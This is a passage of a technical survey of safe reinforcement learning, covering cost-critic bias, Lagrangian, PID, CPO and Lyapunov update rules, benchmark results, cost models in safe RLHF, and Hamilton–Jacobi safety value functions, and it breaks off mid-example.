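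The imbalance gets worse as the agent improves. Off-policy methods keep past steps in a *replay buffer*, which often holds the latest million. Early in training the buffer contains many crashes, but after a million steps without a crash, none remain. The network keeps adjusting its parameters to fit safe states, and because all states share those parameters, its estimates for dangerous states can drift. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a form of forgetting, in which an agent under a new policy returns to dangers it had already learned to avoid.

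The agent is also more likely to correct an underestimate of cost than an overestimate. If the critic's estimate is too low at 19 m, the agent eventually drives there, crashes and raises the estimate, so it corrects the error only after violating the constraint. If the estimate is too high at 40 m, where the car could stop comfortably, the agent stays away and may never discover the error.

### Why cost errors matter more than reward errors

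A uniform error in estimated reward need not make the policy worse, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver note, because adding 5 to the estimate for every action doesn't change which action is best. Estimated cost, however, is compared with a fixed limit, so a uniform error can change whether a policy appears to meet that limit. If a policy's true cost is 12, the limit is 10 and the critic's estimate is 5 too low, the estimated cost is 7 and the policy appears safe. A Lagrangian method that relies on this estimate then reduces the weight on cost when it should increase it. Wu and colleagues stress that even a small error near the limit can move the weight in the wrong direction.

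Errors in reward estimates can also change how actions are ranked if the errors differ between actions, as happened in the Atari games. But cost estimates have to both rank actions correctly and be accurate enough to compare with the constraint limit.

The limit can also be very small on the critic's scale. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, convert a limit d on the undiscounted cost of a run of T steps into a limit on the critic's output with the formula

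d (1 − γ^T) / (T (1 − γ))

In the navigation tasks, the limit d is 10 unsafe steps per run, the run length T is 400 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.975, so the equivalent limit on the critic's discounted estimate is 1.0. If that estimate is 0.5 too low on average, a policy with 15 unsafe steps per run appears to meet the limit of 10.

A fixed limit also selects for underestimates when the agent is not minimising cost. Suppose five fast routes each have a true cost of 12, the limit is 10, and each estimate is independently off by +3 or −3 with equal probability. Every route breaks the constraint, but each has a 50% chance of being estimated at 9. There is a 97% chance that at least one route appears to meet the limit, and an agent seeking speed will take such a route.

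*On-policy* methods, which learn only from fresh runs of the current policy, avoid part of this problem. They can measure the policy's present cost directly and need the critic only to predict how a change in the policy would affect that cost. However, they need many more runs.

### What the measurements found

Gao and colleagues measured the bias in the cost estimates of two on-policy methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts λ with a standard feedback controller. At various points in training, they compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 runs under the current policy. Both methods consistently underestimated cost across several simulated tasks.

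Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy method, using two example tasks and 100 runs per comparison. They found that it severely underestimated cost and complied poorly with the limit. Both papers plot the bias over training but give no numerical values. Using 100 runs instead of 1,000 makes the second measurement about three times as noisy. If the discounted cost had a standard deviation of 5 across runs, the standard error would be 0.16 with 1,000 runs and 0.5 with 100.

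Both papers attribute the bias to the minimisation described above. This explanation fits SAC-Lagrangian better than CPO, which trains its critic on runs of the current policy without taking a minimum in the target. Initialisation may be another, simpler cause. An untrained network usually outputs values close to zero, while the true costs are positive, so a critic that learns slowly will underestimate them early in training even if the training method does not favour low estimates.

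The results of Li and colleagues are consistent with this. On five navigation tasks where costs are rare, they trained each method ten times and compared the critics' outputs with the costs of recorded test runs. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost and the agents exceeded the limit. They conclude that this bias, more than the way the agent explores, is the main obstacle when costs are rare. Later in training, the critics of the older off-policy methods either overestimated cost or were unstable, while the error of Li and colleagues' own method, COX-Q, settled near zero. Critics therefore often underestimate cost, but not always, especially when the method already includes a correction.

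Experiments that change only the bias correction give better evidence that bias in the estimated cost causes constraint violations. Observing the two together is weaker evidence, because a policy that changes quickly could produce both.

### An upper bound from several critics

The method of Wu and colleagues, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains E cost critics on the same data, starting from different random parameters. In place of a single estimate it uses

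Q_UCB(s, a) = mean of the E estimates + k × their standard deviation

where UCB stands for *upper confidence bound*. If five critics output 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.4. With k = 0.5 the bound is 10.7, and with k = 2 it is 12.8. The idea is that the critics disagree where they have little data, so the agent becomes more cautious there.

When Wu and colleagues set k to zero and left the rest of CAL unchanged, violations rose significantly. On two of the harder navigation tasks, the agent never found a policy that satisfied the limit. Larger values of k generally reduced the cost, but too large a value also reduced the reward. Raising the cost estimate therefore helps, but it has much the same effect as setting a stricter limit, so these results don't quite show that the critic's bias caused the violations.

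CAL also has a way of reducing its own caution. It replaces the weight λ on cost with

max(0, λ − c (d − Q_UCB))

where Q_UCB is averaged over states and actions and c is a positive constant. With λ = 1 and c = 10, the weight rises to 3 if the bound is 0.2 above the limit and drops to zero if it is 0.1 or more below. The policy then swings less from one side of the limit to the other. As it stays in the same region, the agent collects more data there, the critics agree more closely and the safety margin shrinks. Wu and colleagues observed this in their tests, and found severe swings without the extra term. Their theorem says that the updates of the policy and λ calm down near a local optimum if c is large enough. It does not say that the true cost is below Q_UCB.

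The bound can fail when all the critics have the same error. If the true value is 10 and all five critics output 1, their standard deviation is zero and the bound is 1 for any k. This can easily happen when critics are trained on the same data, especially if the data contains no crashes. Wu and colleagues report a case of this kind in a navigation task with rare costs, where the bound stayed at or below the true value early in training.

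CAL also placed bids for 47,244 advertisers in a test on a real advertising platform. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment, and the policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week CAL still missed 17.3% of the targets, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and it brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method.

Li and colleagues compared CAL with SACLag, a simpler Lagrangian method, in three simulated driving scenarios. In 6,000 test runs, CAL had 245 collisions and SACLag had 282. They trained each method only once, so a difference of this size could be partly due to chance.

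### Extra cost near remembered dangers

Gao and colleagues take a different approach in MICE, short for Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation. The agent keeps a memory of recent states in which it incurred a cost, and adds an artificial cost to states that resemble them. To calculate it, MICE first compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers and finds the ten remembered states closest to the current one. If these are at distances l_1 to l_10, the added cost is

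c_I = √( Σ ξ / (l_i² + ξ) )

where ξ is 0.001. Ten remembered states at a distance of 0.1 give an added cost of 0.95, and ten at a distance of 1 give 0.10. MICE then rescales this number and trains its critic towards

c + β c_I + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

where the factor β controls the size of the correction.

The memory suits tasks in which a robot can drive through a forbidden zone and incur a cost at every step, as in most of the navigation tests. It is less suited to the car, which incurs a cost only when it touches the wall. The memory therefore contains states at zero distance, which are not very similar to the state of a car travelling at 10 m/s, 19 m from the wall. Information about the cost has to reach that earlier state through bootstrapping. Gao and colleagues suggest instead storing states with a high expected total cost. This would include the state at 19 m only if the agent already had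 a good estimate of that state's future cost.

On eight simulated tasks, each run with six random seeds, MICE reduced violations compared with several established methods and earned similar or better rewards. In the four tasks that required a robot to run without exceeding a speed limit, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Its critic produced higher cost estimates than the other methods did, and the error in its estimates approached zero.

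Two further comparisons suggest that it matters which states receive the extra cost. Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states alike, so it doesn't help the agent tell which to avoid. They also tried using the higher estimate from two separately trained critics, a simple method similar to CAL's bound. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, and they attribute what remained to the two networks making similar errors.

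### Does MICE converge to the right answer?

To keep the added cost from making the critic too high, MICE adjusts β after the nth update by the rule

new β = max{ γ^n (β − α (Q_n − Q\*) / c_I), 0 }

Here α is the learning rate, Q_n the current estimate and Q\* the optimal cost value. The rule tends to raise β when the estimate is too low and lowers β when the estimate is too high. But the agent does not know Q\*, and would not need the correction if it did.

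In practice, Gao and colleagues replace Q\* with the discounted cost of sampled runs under the current policy. This substitute is sensible because the constraint applies to that policy. But it works poorly for rare failures, because a small sample of runs often contains none. The sampled cost is then zero, so every positive estimate looks too high and the rule reduces β, even if the critic is already underestimating the danger.

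Gao and colleagues prove that the critic converges to Q\* with probability 1. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, that the agent stores its estimates in a table, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often, which for the car would mean infinitely many crashes. None of these assumptions fits a neural network that learns from a limited number of runs.

The proof also depends on the factor γ^n, which shrinks the added cost towards zero. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and less than 0.0001 after 1,000. As the added cost vanishes, the MICE update approaches the ordinary one, which is known to converge under these conditions. The theorem therefore shows that the correction causes no lasting error in tabular estimates, but not that it removes underestimation. If a network began to underestimate previously learned dangers late in training,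 the formula would add almost no correction.

The proof also does not fully cover the stated update. The next action a′ comes from the current policy, so if that policy stayed fixed, the estimates would converge to that policy's cost. They would converge to Q\* only if the policy became optimal. The proof takes this step from the analysis of ordinary value functions without showing that the policy becomes optimal.

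A second theorem limits the cost after each policy update. For the paper's settings, γ = 0.99 and a maximum policy change of 0.01, it is at most about

d − I + 1,400 e

where I is the expected total of the added cost. The number e is the largest average change in future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. MICE improves on the corresponding bound for CPO by subtracting I, but I shrinks along with β. If e is 0.1, the last term is 140, while an agent that incurs a cost of at most 1 per step can never have a discounted total above 100. The evidence that MICE works in large problems therefore comes from the experiments.

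### What overestimation costs

An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of data, has more reason to overestimate cost, since it cannot try an action and discover that the critic was wrong. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, train their cost critic to minimise

(Q_C(s, a) − target)² − w Q_C(s, a)

on average, where the second term covers the actions that the learned policy would choose and w is a positive weight. This term rewards higher estimates, so the critic settles above the value that fits the data best. They also use an ensemble bound of the same form as CAL's when they check the limit.

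*LexiSafe* (2026) trains its cost value function with an asymmetric loss, which can penalise low estimates more than high ones. Suppose the cost is 10 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest. The ordinary squared error is smallest when the estimate is the average, which is 1. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the loss is smallest at 5.

All these methods reduce the number of policies the agent can use. If the critic overestimates every cost by 50%, a limit of 25 becomes a limit of 16.7 in practice, and the agent rejects policies whose true cost falls between the two. This can lower rewards, as shown in a comparison by Guo and colleagues that includes CPQ, an older offline method that deliberately assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions. They scale the results so that a cost below 1 is safe and a reward of 1 equals the best run in the data. On a two-legged walking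 task, CPQ had a safe cost of 0.96 but a reward of only 0.08, while their own method was also safe and earned 0.74. The methods differ in other ways too, so not all of this gap is due to pessimism.

Nor did pessimism always make CPQ safe. On another running task, its cost was 14.7 times the limit.

How cautious the policy becomes also depends on details that have little to do with safety. Wu and colleagues ran CAL with 20 training updates per environment step and used costs that varied smoothly, such as the robot's speed. When Li and colleagues used costs of 0 or 1 instead, 20 updates per step quickly made the policy too cautious to earn much reward, so they reduced the number to one. A value of k that works well for one task or training schedule may therefore be too high for another. The agent may not correct its excess caution, because it avoids the actions that would show its cost estimates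 are too high.

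## Policy updates that aim to respect a cost limit

Once an agent has estimates of its future cost, it needs a rule for changing its policy without exceeding the limit. Some model-free algorithms for CMDPs penalize cost and adjust the size of the penalty. Others check each new policy against the limit before adopting it, or turn the limit on total cost into a separate condition for every state. All of them are based on theorems, but their implementations replace exact quantities in those theorems with samples and the outputs of neural networks.

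### Lagrangian methods

The score that a Lagrangian method maximises is

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

After each policy update, the agent adjusts the weight λ:

new λ = max{0, λ + K (J_C − d)}

where K is a step size. If the average cost is 45, the limit is 25 and K is 0.01, λ rises by 0.2. The agent can measure J_C by averaging the costs of recent runs, so the rule for λ needs neither a dynamics model nor a critic.

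It also spares the programmer from guessing a fixed penalty. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed that results can be very sensitive to that guess. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

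The drawback is that the cost tends to swing above and below the limit during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this with control theory. The rule for λ adds up past violations, which makes it a form of *integral control*. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. By then λ is too high, and it pushes the cost well below the limit before λ comes down again.

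For example, suppose each policy update changes the cost by 4 × (1 − λ), so the cost holds steady when the weight λ is 1. The limit is 25, K is 0.01, and training starts with a cost of 25 and λ at zero. The cost climbs to 45 after eight updates. After about sixteen it is back at 25, but λ has reached 2, so the cost keeps falling to about 5, and the cycle repeats.

Stooke and colleagues replace the rule with a *PID controller*, a standard device in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

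λ = max{0, K_P (J_C − d) + K_I × (sum of past violations) + K_D × (latest rise in J_C)}

The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation and stops raising λ when the violation ends. In the example, K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01 limit the peak cost to about 33, and the cost then settles towards 25 without dropping below it. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is rising quickly, even if it is still under the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

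The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. In one task, a four-legged robot has to press buttons while avoiding hazards. Under the ordinary rule, the robot's cost oscillated around each of four limits between 50 and 200, and adding the proportional term damped these oscillations. Increasing the integral gain K_I also reduced them, but the penalty weight λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

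The improvement may depend on the task or the implementation. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after a lot of tuning. There is also no proof that the PID rule keeps a neural policy within its limit. Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds damping in a simplified, smooth problem, and leave a more rigorous analysis for later. Convergence proofs for the ordinary rule assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that this may lead to many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

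### Whether the right weight exists

All this assumes that some value of λ leads to the best safe policy. For any λ, the highest possible score is at least the reward of the best safe policy, because a policy within the cost limit incurs no penalty. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that minimises this highest score. Any remaining difference between the minimised score and the best safe reward is called the *duality gap*, and many optimisation problems have one.

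*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that CMDPs have no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit. The gap is zero because an agent can mix policies. Suppose a fast route earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 40, a slow route earns 4 at a cost of 10, and the limit is 25. An agent that takes each route half the time earns 7 on average, at an average cost of 25. With λ = 0.2, both routes have a score, reward − λ(cost − limit), of 7, so the dual problem also gives 7.

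The proof extends this to all policies using the share of discounted time an agent spends in each state-action pair. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and for any mixture of two policies' shares, there is a policy that produces that mixture.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the theorem as an equivalence between the constrained problem and ordinary reinforcement learning with a weighted reward. The equivalence is between the best achievable values, so finding the right λ does not guarantee a safe policy. At λ = 0.2 the fast route has the same score as the mixture, so a learning algorithm may well return the fast route, which has a cost of 40. At a slightly higher λ it returns the slow route, whose cost is 15 below the limit.

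The theorem also allows every possible policy, while a neural network can represent only some of them. Suppose that for any policy, the network can match its action probabilities in every state with a total error of at most ν. Paternain and colleagues prove that the answer to the dual problem then falls short of the best safe reward by at most

(B_0 + λ′ B) ν / (1 − γ)

where B_0 and B are the largest reward and cost per step and λ′ is the best weight for a slightly stricter limit. With B_0, B and λ′ all equal to 1 and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 costs at most 2, when the total reward can be at most 100. An error of 0.1 costs up to 20.

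Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policy networks do not meet this condition with a small ν, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell-shaped distribution over actions. For example, if a drone can safely pass a tree on either side, a policy that goes left half the time and right half the time is safe, but a single bell curve with the same mean is centred on flying straight at the tree.

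Their convergence theorem also makes the demanding assumption that, for every λ, the learning algorithm finds a policy whose score is within a fixed distance of the best possible one. Nobody can check this for a deep network. In practice, programs usually take a few steps towards a better policy and then update λ. The paper compares the two approaches on a small grid, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each λ, and shrank more slowly with a single approximate policy step. Forcing the policy to act the same way throughout each group of cells made the gap larger.

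Unknown dynamics can also reintroduce the duality gap. A cautious designer may want one policy that meets the cost limit under every possible set of dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of such a problem with a positive gap, which disappears when the range of possible dynamics contains only one. There may therefore be no correct λ for finding such a policy.

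### Constrained policy optimisation

CPO, the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy close to the limit during training, whereas a Lagrangian method aims for a policy that meets it in the end. Before adopting a new policy, CPO predicts its cost from runs of the old one. The prediction uses the *advantage*,

A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s)

which is the extra future cost of taking action a once instead of following the current policy. (For costs, a positive advantage is bad.) If π is the old policy and π′ the new one, then exactly

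J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (average advantage) / (1 − γ)

where the average covers the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The agent has not yet run π′, so it does not know which states those are. CPO uses the states that π visited instead.

The error in this prediction depends on how differently the two policies behave. Let D be the average difference between their action probabilities, measured by *total variation distance*, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. A different action leads to different states later on, and these differences build up over time. The visit frequencies of the two policies can differ by up to 2γD/(1 − γ) in total. If ε is the largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any state, the error in the predicted cost is therefore at most

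2γεD / (1 − γ)²

CPO keeps D small with a *trust region*. It accepts only policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one, another measure of the difference between probability distributions, is at most δ. This implies that D is at most √(δ/2). A new policy whose predicted cost is within the limit then satisfies

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the possible excess is 140. The usual limit in Safety Gym is 25, although that figure is undiscounted. If the cost is spread evenly over a run of 1,000 steps, 25 corresponds to a discounted total of only 2.5. To bring the excess down to 2.5 with the same ε, δ would have to be about 3,000 times smaller. (Smaller steps also reduce ε, so the true requirement is less extreme.)

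An ε of this size is easy to reach. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, the old policy always brakes in time, and the new policy coasts 10% of the time when the car with weak brakes is 21 m from the wall. That alone makes ε about 0.07. The trust region may not prevent this change, because it limits the average difference between the policies over all visited states, and the car may rarely be in this state.

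Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that adds the error bound to the predicted cost before comparing the total with the limit. With this update, if the first policy is safe, all later ones are too. But when γ is close to 1, the error bound is so large that the policy can hardly change, so CPO leaves the bound out. The theorem for CPO therefore does not rule out violations, even with perfect estimates.

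The program simplifies the problem further. For a network with parameters θ, it finds the change Δθ that solves

maximise g · Δθ subject to J_C(π) − d + b · Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθ · HΔθ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the slopes of reward and cost with respect to the parameters, and H describes how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. CPO estimates all three from one batch of runs. The solution includes a weight on cost, like λ, which CPO recalculates at each update. CPO then shortens the step until the estimated cost meets the limit. If no step within the trust region can meet the limit, it takes a recovery step solely to reduce cost.

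The theorem does not account for estimation errors. A cost critic estimates the advantages, and Gao and colleagues found that CPO's critic consistently underestimates cost. Sampling also adds noise. A typical Safety Gym batch of 30,000 steps contains 30 runs, so if the cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 50, the estimate of J_C has a standard error of about 9. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that such errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that these steps do not always work well.

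To allow for the errors, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the cost in most of their experiments, equal to the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, as predicted by a model learned during training. With this margin, CPO kept the cost close to the limit on simulated robots from a single point to a simple humanoid. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region was less steady. With the Lagrangian method, for example, the four-legged robot roughly met the limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update, and its cost then rose faster than λ could respond.

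Later methods use the same basic prediction. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a similar worst-case bound for problems that limit the average cost per step. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the surrogates that CPO calculates from runs of the current policy.

### From a total limit to a condition at each state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give every state its own budget for future cost. A *Lyapunov function* in control theory tracks a quantity such as energy that a stable system gradually loses. Here the quantity is the remaining budget L(s), which is never negative and must satisfy

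c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) in every state, and L(start) ≤ d

The cost of the current step plus the expected budget at the next step must not exceed the current budget. If the agent picks only actions that meet this condition, summing over the steps shows that its expected total cost is at most L(start), the budget at the start state, which is within the limit. The agent can therefore check a limit on the whole run one state at a time.

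A good L is hard to find. Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy known to be safe. The baseline's own cost value function V_C qualifies as L, but it forbids any action that raises expected cost above the baseline's, so they add an allowance. If the baseline has an expected cost of 10 over a run of 1,000 steps and the limit is 25, the agent can spread the unused 15 equally, as an extra 0.015 per step. If the shares did not have to be equal, maximising the sum of the allowances over all states would give everything to the state that the baseline visits least, which does little for the agent elsewhere.

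These calculations need the baseline's exact V_C and the transition probabilities, so they assume the dynamics are known. Chow and colleagues also prove that the permitted policies include the best one, provided the baseline is already close to it. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify because it requires a good estimate of the baseline's distance from the best policy, which is unknown.

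In large problems, neural networks have to estimate the budgets and the expected cost of each action. If estimation errors let the agent exceed the budget by e in every state, the expected cost can exceed the limit by e times the length of the run. With an e of 0.05 and a run of 1,000 steps, the excess can reach 50, twice the usual Safety Gym limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extended the approach to continuous actions such as motor forces, which the 2018 algorithms could not easily handle.

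Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, avoid the need for a near-optimal baseline. Alongside the usual estimate of future cost, their agent learns a *backward value function* B(s), the expected cost it has already incurred by the time it reaches state s. The condition at each state is then

B(s) + Q_C(s, a) − c(s) ≤ d

averaged over the policy's actions. The formula subtracts c(s) because both estimates include it. If the agent has on average incurred 15 before reaching a state with no cost of its own, an action with a future cost of 8 is acceptable under a limit of 25, and one with a future cost of 12 is not. The agent learns B by bootstrapping in reverse, from the previous state's estimate, so it needs no dynamics model.

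However, B is an average over runs. If half the runs reach a state with a cost of 0 and half with a cost of 30, the agent treats every run as if its cost were 15. *Saute RL* avoids this by including the remaining budget in the state, so the policy can become more careful when little is left.

Satija and colleagues prove that a safe policy remains safe after an update if the action probabilities change slowly enough. In every state, the total variation distance must be at most

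(d − V_C(start)) / (2 c_max T²)

where c_max is the largest cost per step and T the length of a run. With a limit of 25, a current cost of 15, c_max = 1 and T = 1,000, this is 0.000005. Even if the margin stayed at 10, the agent would need at least 200,000 updates to change completely from one action to another in some state. As the cost approaches the limit, the permitted change shrinks to zero.

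The theorem also assumes exact value functions and an environment that never ends, where the agent can reach every state from every other. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their implementations do not meet these assumptions. The implementations train neural networks with a discount factor, which the theory lacks, and start from a random policy that may already be unsafe, so they rely on recovery steps like CPO's. In most of their tests, the agent kept to the limit better than one trained with a Lyapunov method, though it earned somewhat less reward on a grid with pits. When a point robot had to run in a circle, some training runs with one learning algorithm never recovered from an unsafe policy.

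### What happened on shared benchmarks

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on 18 Safety Gym tasks. For the Lagrangian methods, they added a Lagrangian weight to two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps. They trained every method three times per task. The results below are relative to PPO without a constraint, so a violation of 0.5 means the policy exceeded the limit by half as much as unconstrained PPO did.

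| Algorithm | Final reward | Final violation | Cost throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit, while CPO clearly missed it, reversing the 2017 result. OpenAI called this surprising in *Safety Gym*, its announcement of the benchmark. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones. They also left out the learned safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had used, which may have contributed to the failure.

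The Lagrangian methods traded reward for safety. On the six tasks with a four-legged robot, they earned at most 5% as much reward as unconstrained PPO, so the robot barely performed the tasks. CPO earned 55% as much on those tasks, but exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did.

*Saute RL* reports results on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. During training, an agent with no constraint had an average cost of 19.9, compared with 16.8 for CPO, 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 13.7 for the PID method. The worst tenth of the PID method's runs had a cost of at least 48. The paper's own method had an average cost of 0.2, and zero cost in at least 99% of runs. Its task score was slightly lower, at 2.8 compared with about 2.9 for the others.

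None of the older methods was clearly best in the 2026 tests described earlier, either. Most of the policies that Tetteh and Fleming trained exceeded the cost limit on average, and in the driving scenarios of Li and colleagues, CAL crashed only slightly less often than the simpler SACLag. No theorem about these methods would let an engineer predict such results.

Ray and colleagues also point out that a standard model-free agent with no memory of old runs must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, even with better policy updates. They therefore consider methods with a memory or a dynamics model especially promising.

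### Language models with a learned cost

Developers use the same mathematics to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a *reward model* learns from people's judgements to score how good a response is. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a separate *cost model* for harmfulness and adjusts a Lagrangian weight according to a moving average of its scores. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes, the cost model learns from pairs of responses labelled for which is safer and whether each is safe at all, so that unsafe responses tend to score above zero. In plain text generation, the next state is the text so far plus the next word or part of a word, so the dynamics are known exactly and the uncertainty lies in the cost. When a language model uses tools, the dynamics are unknown again, because the next state includes a website's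 reply or a program's output, which neither the model nor its developers can fully predict. A limit on the average cost is a weak constraint, since nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 meet a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that address such problems, HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the model is safe, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that handle images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable weight.

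## Value functions that say which states are safe

An agent that must never hit a wall needs to know, in every state, whether it can still avoid it. A cost critic indicates this only indirectly, because it estimates an average of future costs. Control engineers calculate a more direct measure, the smallest future safety margin, which an agent can learn to estimate without a dynamics model.

### The smallest margin ahead

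Let l(s) be a number that is positive where the constraint holds and negative where it is violated. For the car, l(s) can be the distance to the wall in metres. (To give the margin negative values, treat the wall as a painted line that the car can cross.) The *safety value* of a state is the smallest margin on the way ahead under the best possible policy:

V(s) = max over policies of [min over time of l(s_t)]

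A state s is viable if V(s) is at least zero. A car with weak brakes doing 10 m/s needs 20 m to stop, so V is 1 when the car is 21 m from a wall and −1 when it is 19 m away.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory, calculates this function, usually by solving a partial differential equation on a grid of states. It can account for disturbances such as wind by assuming that they always push in the worst direction. If the dynamics and the limits on the disturbances are correct, the exact solution identifies every viable state and no others.

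The first obstacle is the size of the grid. With 50 points per dimension, the grid needs 2,500 points for the car's two numbers, 16 billion for six numbers, and about 4 × 10^30 for the 18 numbers of a simulated running robot. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six dimensions. The second obstacle is that the equation contains the dynamics.

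### The safety Bellman equation

The smallest margin ahead is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next state onwards, so

V(s) = min{ l(s), max_a V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. This has the same form as the Bellman equation for cost, but with a minimum in place of a sum.

Suppose the car with weak brakes is 19 m from the wall and chooses an action once a second. Full braking is the best action at every step, and it takes the car through the five states below. The first estimate for each state is its current margin, and each sweep applies the equation once to every state.

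| State | Margin | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 m, 10 m/s | 19 | 10.25 | 4 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 10.25 m, 7.5 m/s | 10.25 | 4 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 m, 5 m/s | 4 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 m, 2.5 m/s | 0.25 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 m, stopped | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The collision spreads back one state per sweep, and after four sweeps the estimate at 19 m is correct.

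This worked because the first estimates were the margins. For a car parked 5 m from the wall, the next state is the same as the present one, so the equation becomes V = min{5, V}. Every number up to 5 satisfies it, so if a network's estimate starts at −3, training on this equation will not correct it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed this problem with a discount factor:

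V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max_a V(s′) }

For the parked car with γ = 0.99, only V = 5 satisfies this version. An estimate of −3 is 8 too low, and each sweep reduces that error by 1%. For any table of values, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as it does for ordinary value functions.

An agent can learn from this equation without a model because the environment supplies s′ whenever the agent acts. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action and moves it towards

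(1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max_a′ Q(s′, a′) }

The agent needs to measure the margin l(s), which takes more information than detecting a crash. This lets it learn from near misses, because the margin shows how close they were even though no crash occurred. The target never exceeds l(s), so estimates of safety cannot grow without limit, but they can still be too high because the agent takes the largest of several uncertain estimates.

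Fisac and colleagues checked Q-learning results against exact solutions for small systems, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. No exact solution is available for comparison at that size.

### What discounting changes

The discounted equation gives some weight to the current margin, which is never smaller than the smallest margin ahead. The discounted value is therefore never below the true value, so any error from discounting makes a state look safer than it is.

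The braking car shows how large the mistake can be. With γ = 0.9, working back from the stopped car gives

- 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.88
- 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−0.88) = −0.39
- 0.1 × 10.25 + 0.9 × (−0.39) = 0.68
- 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 0.68 = 2.5

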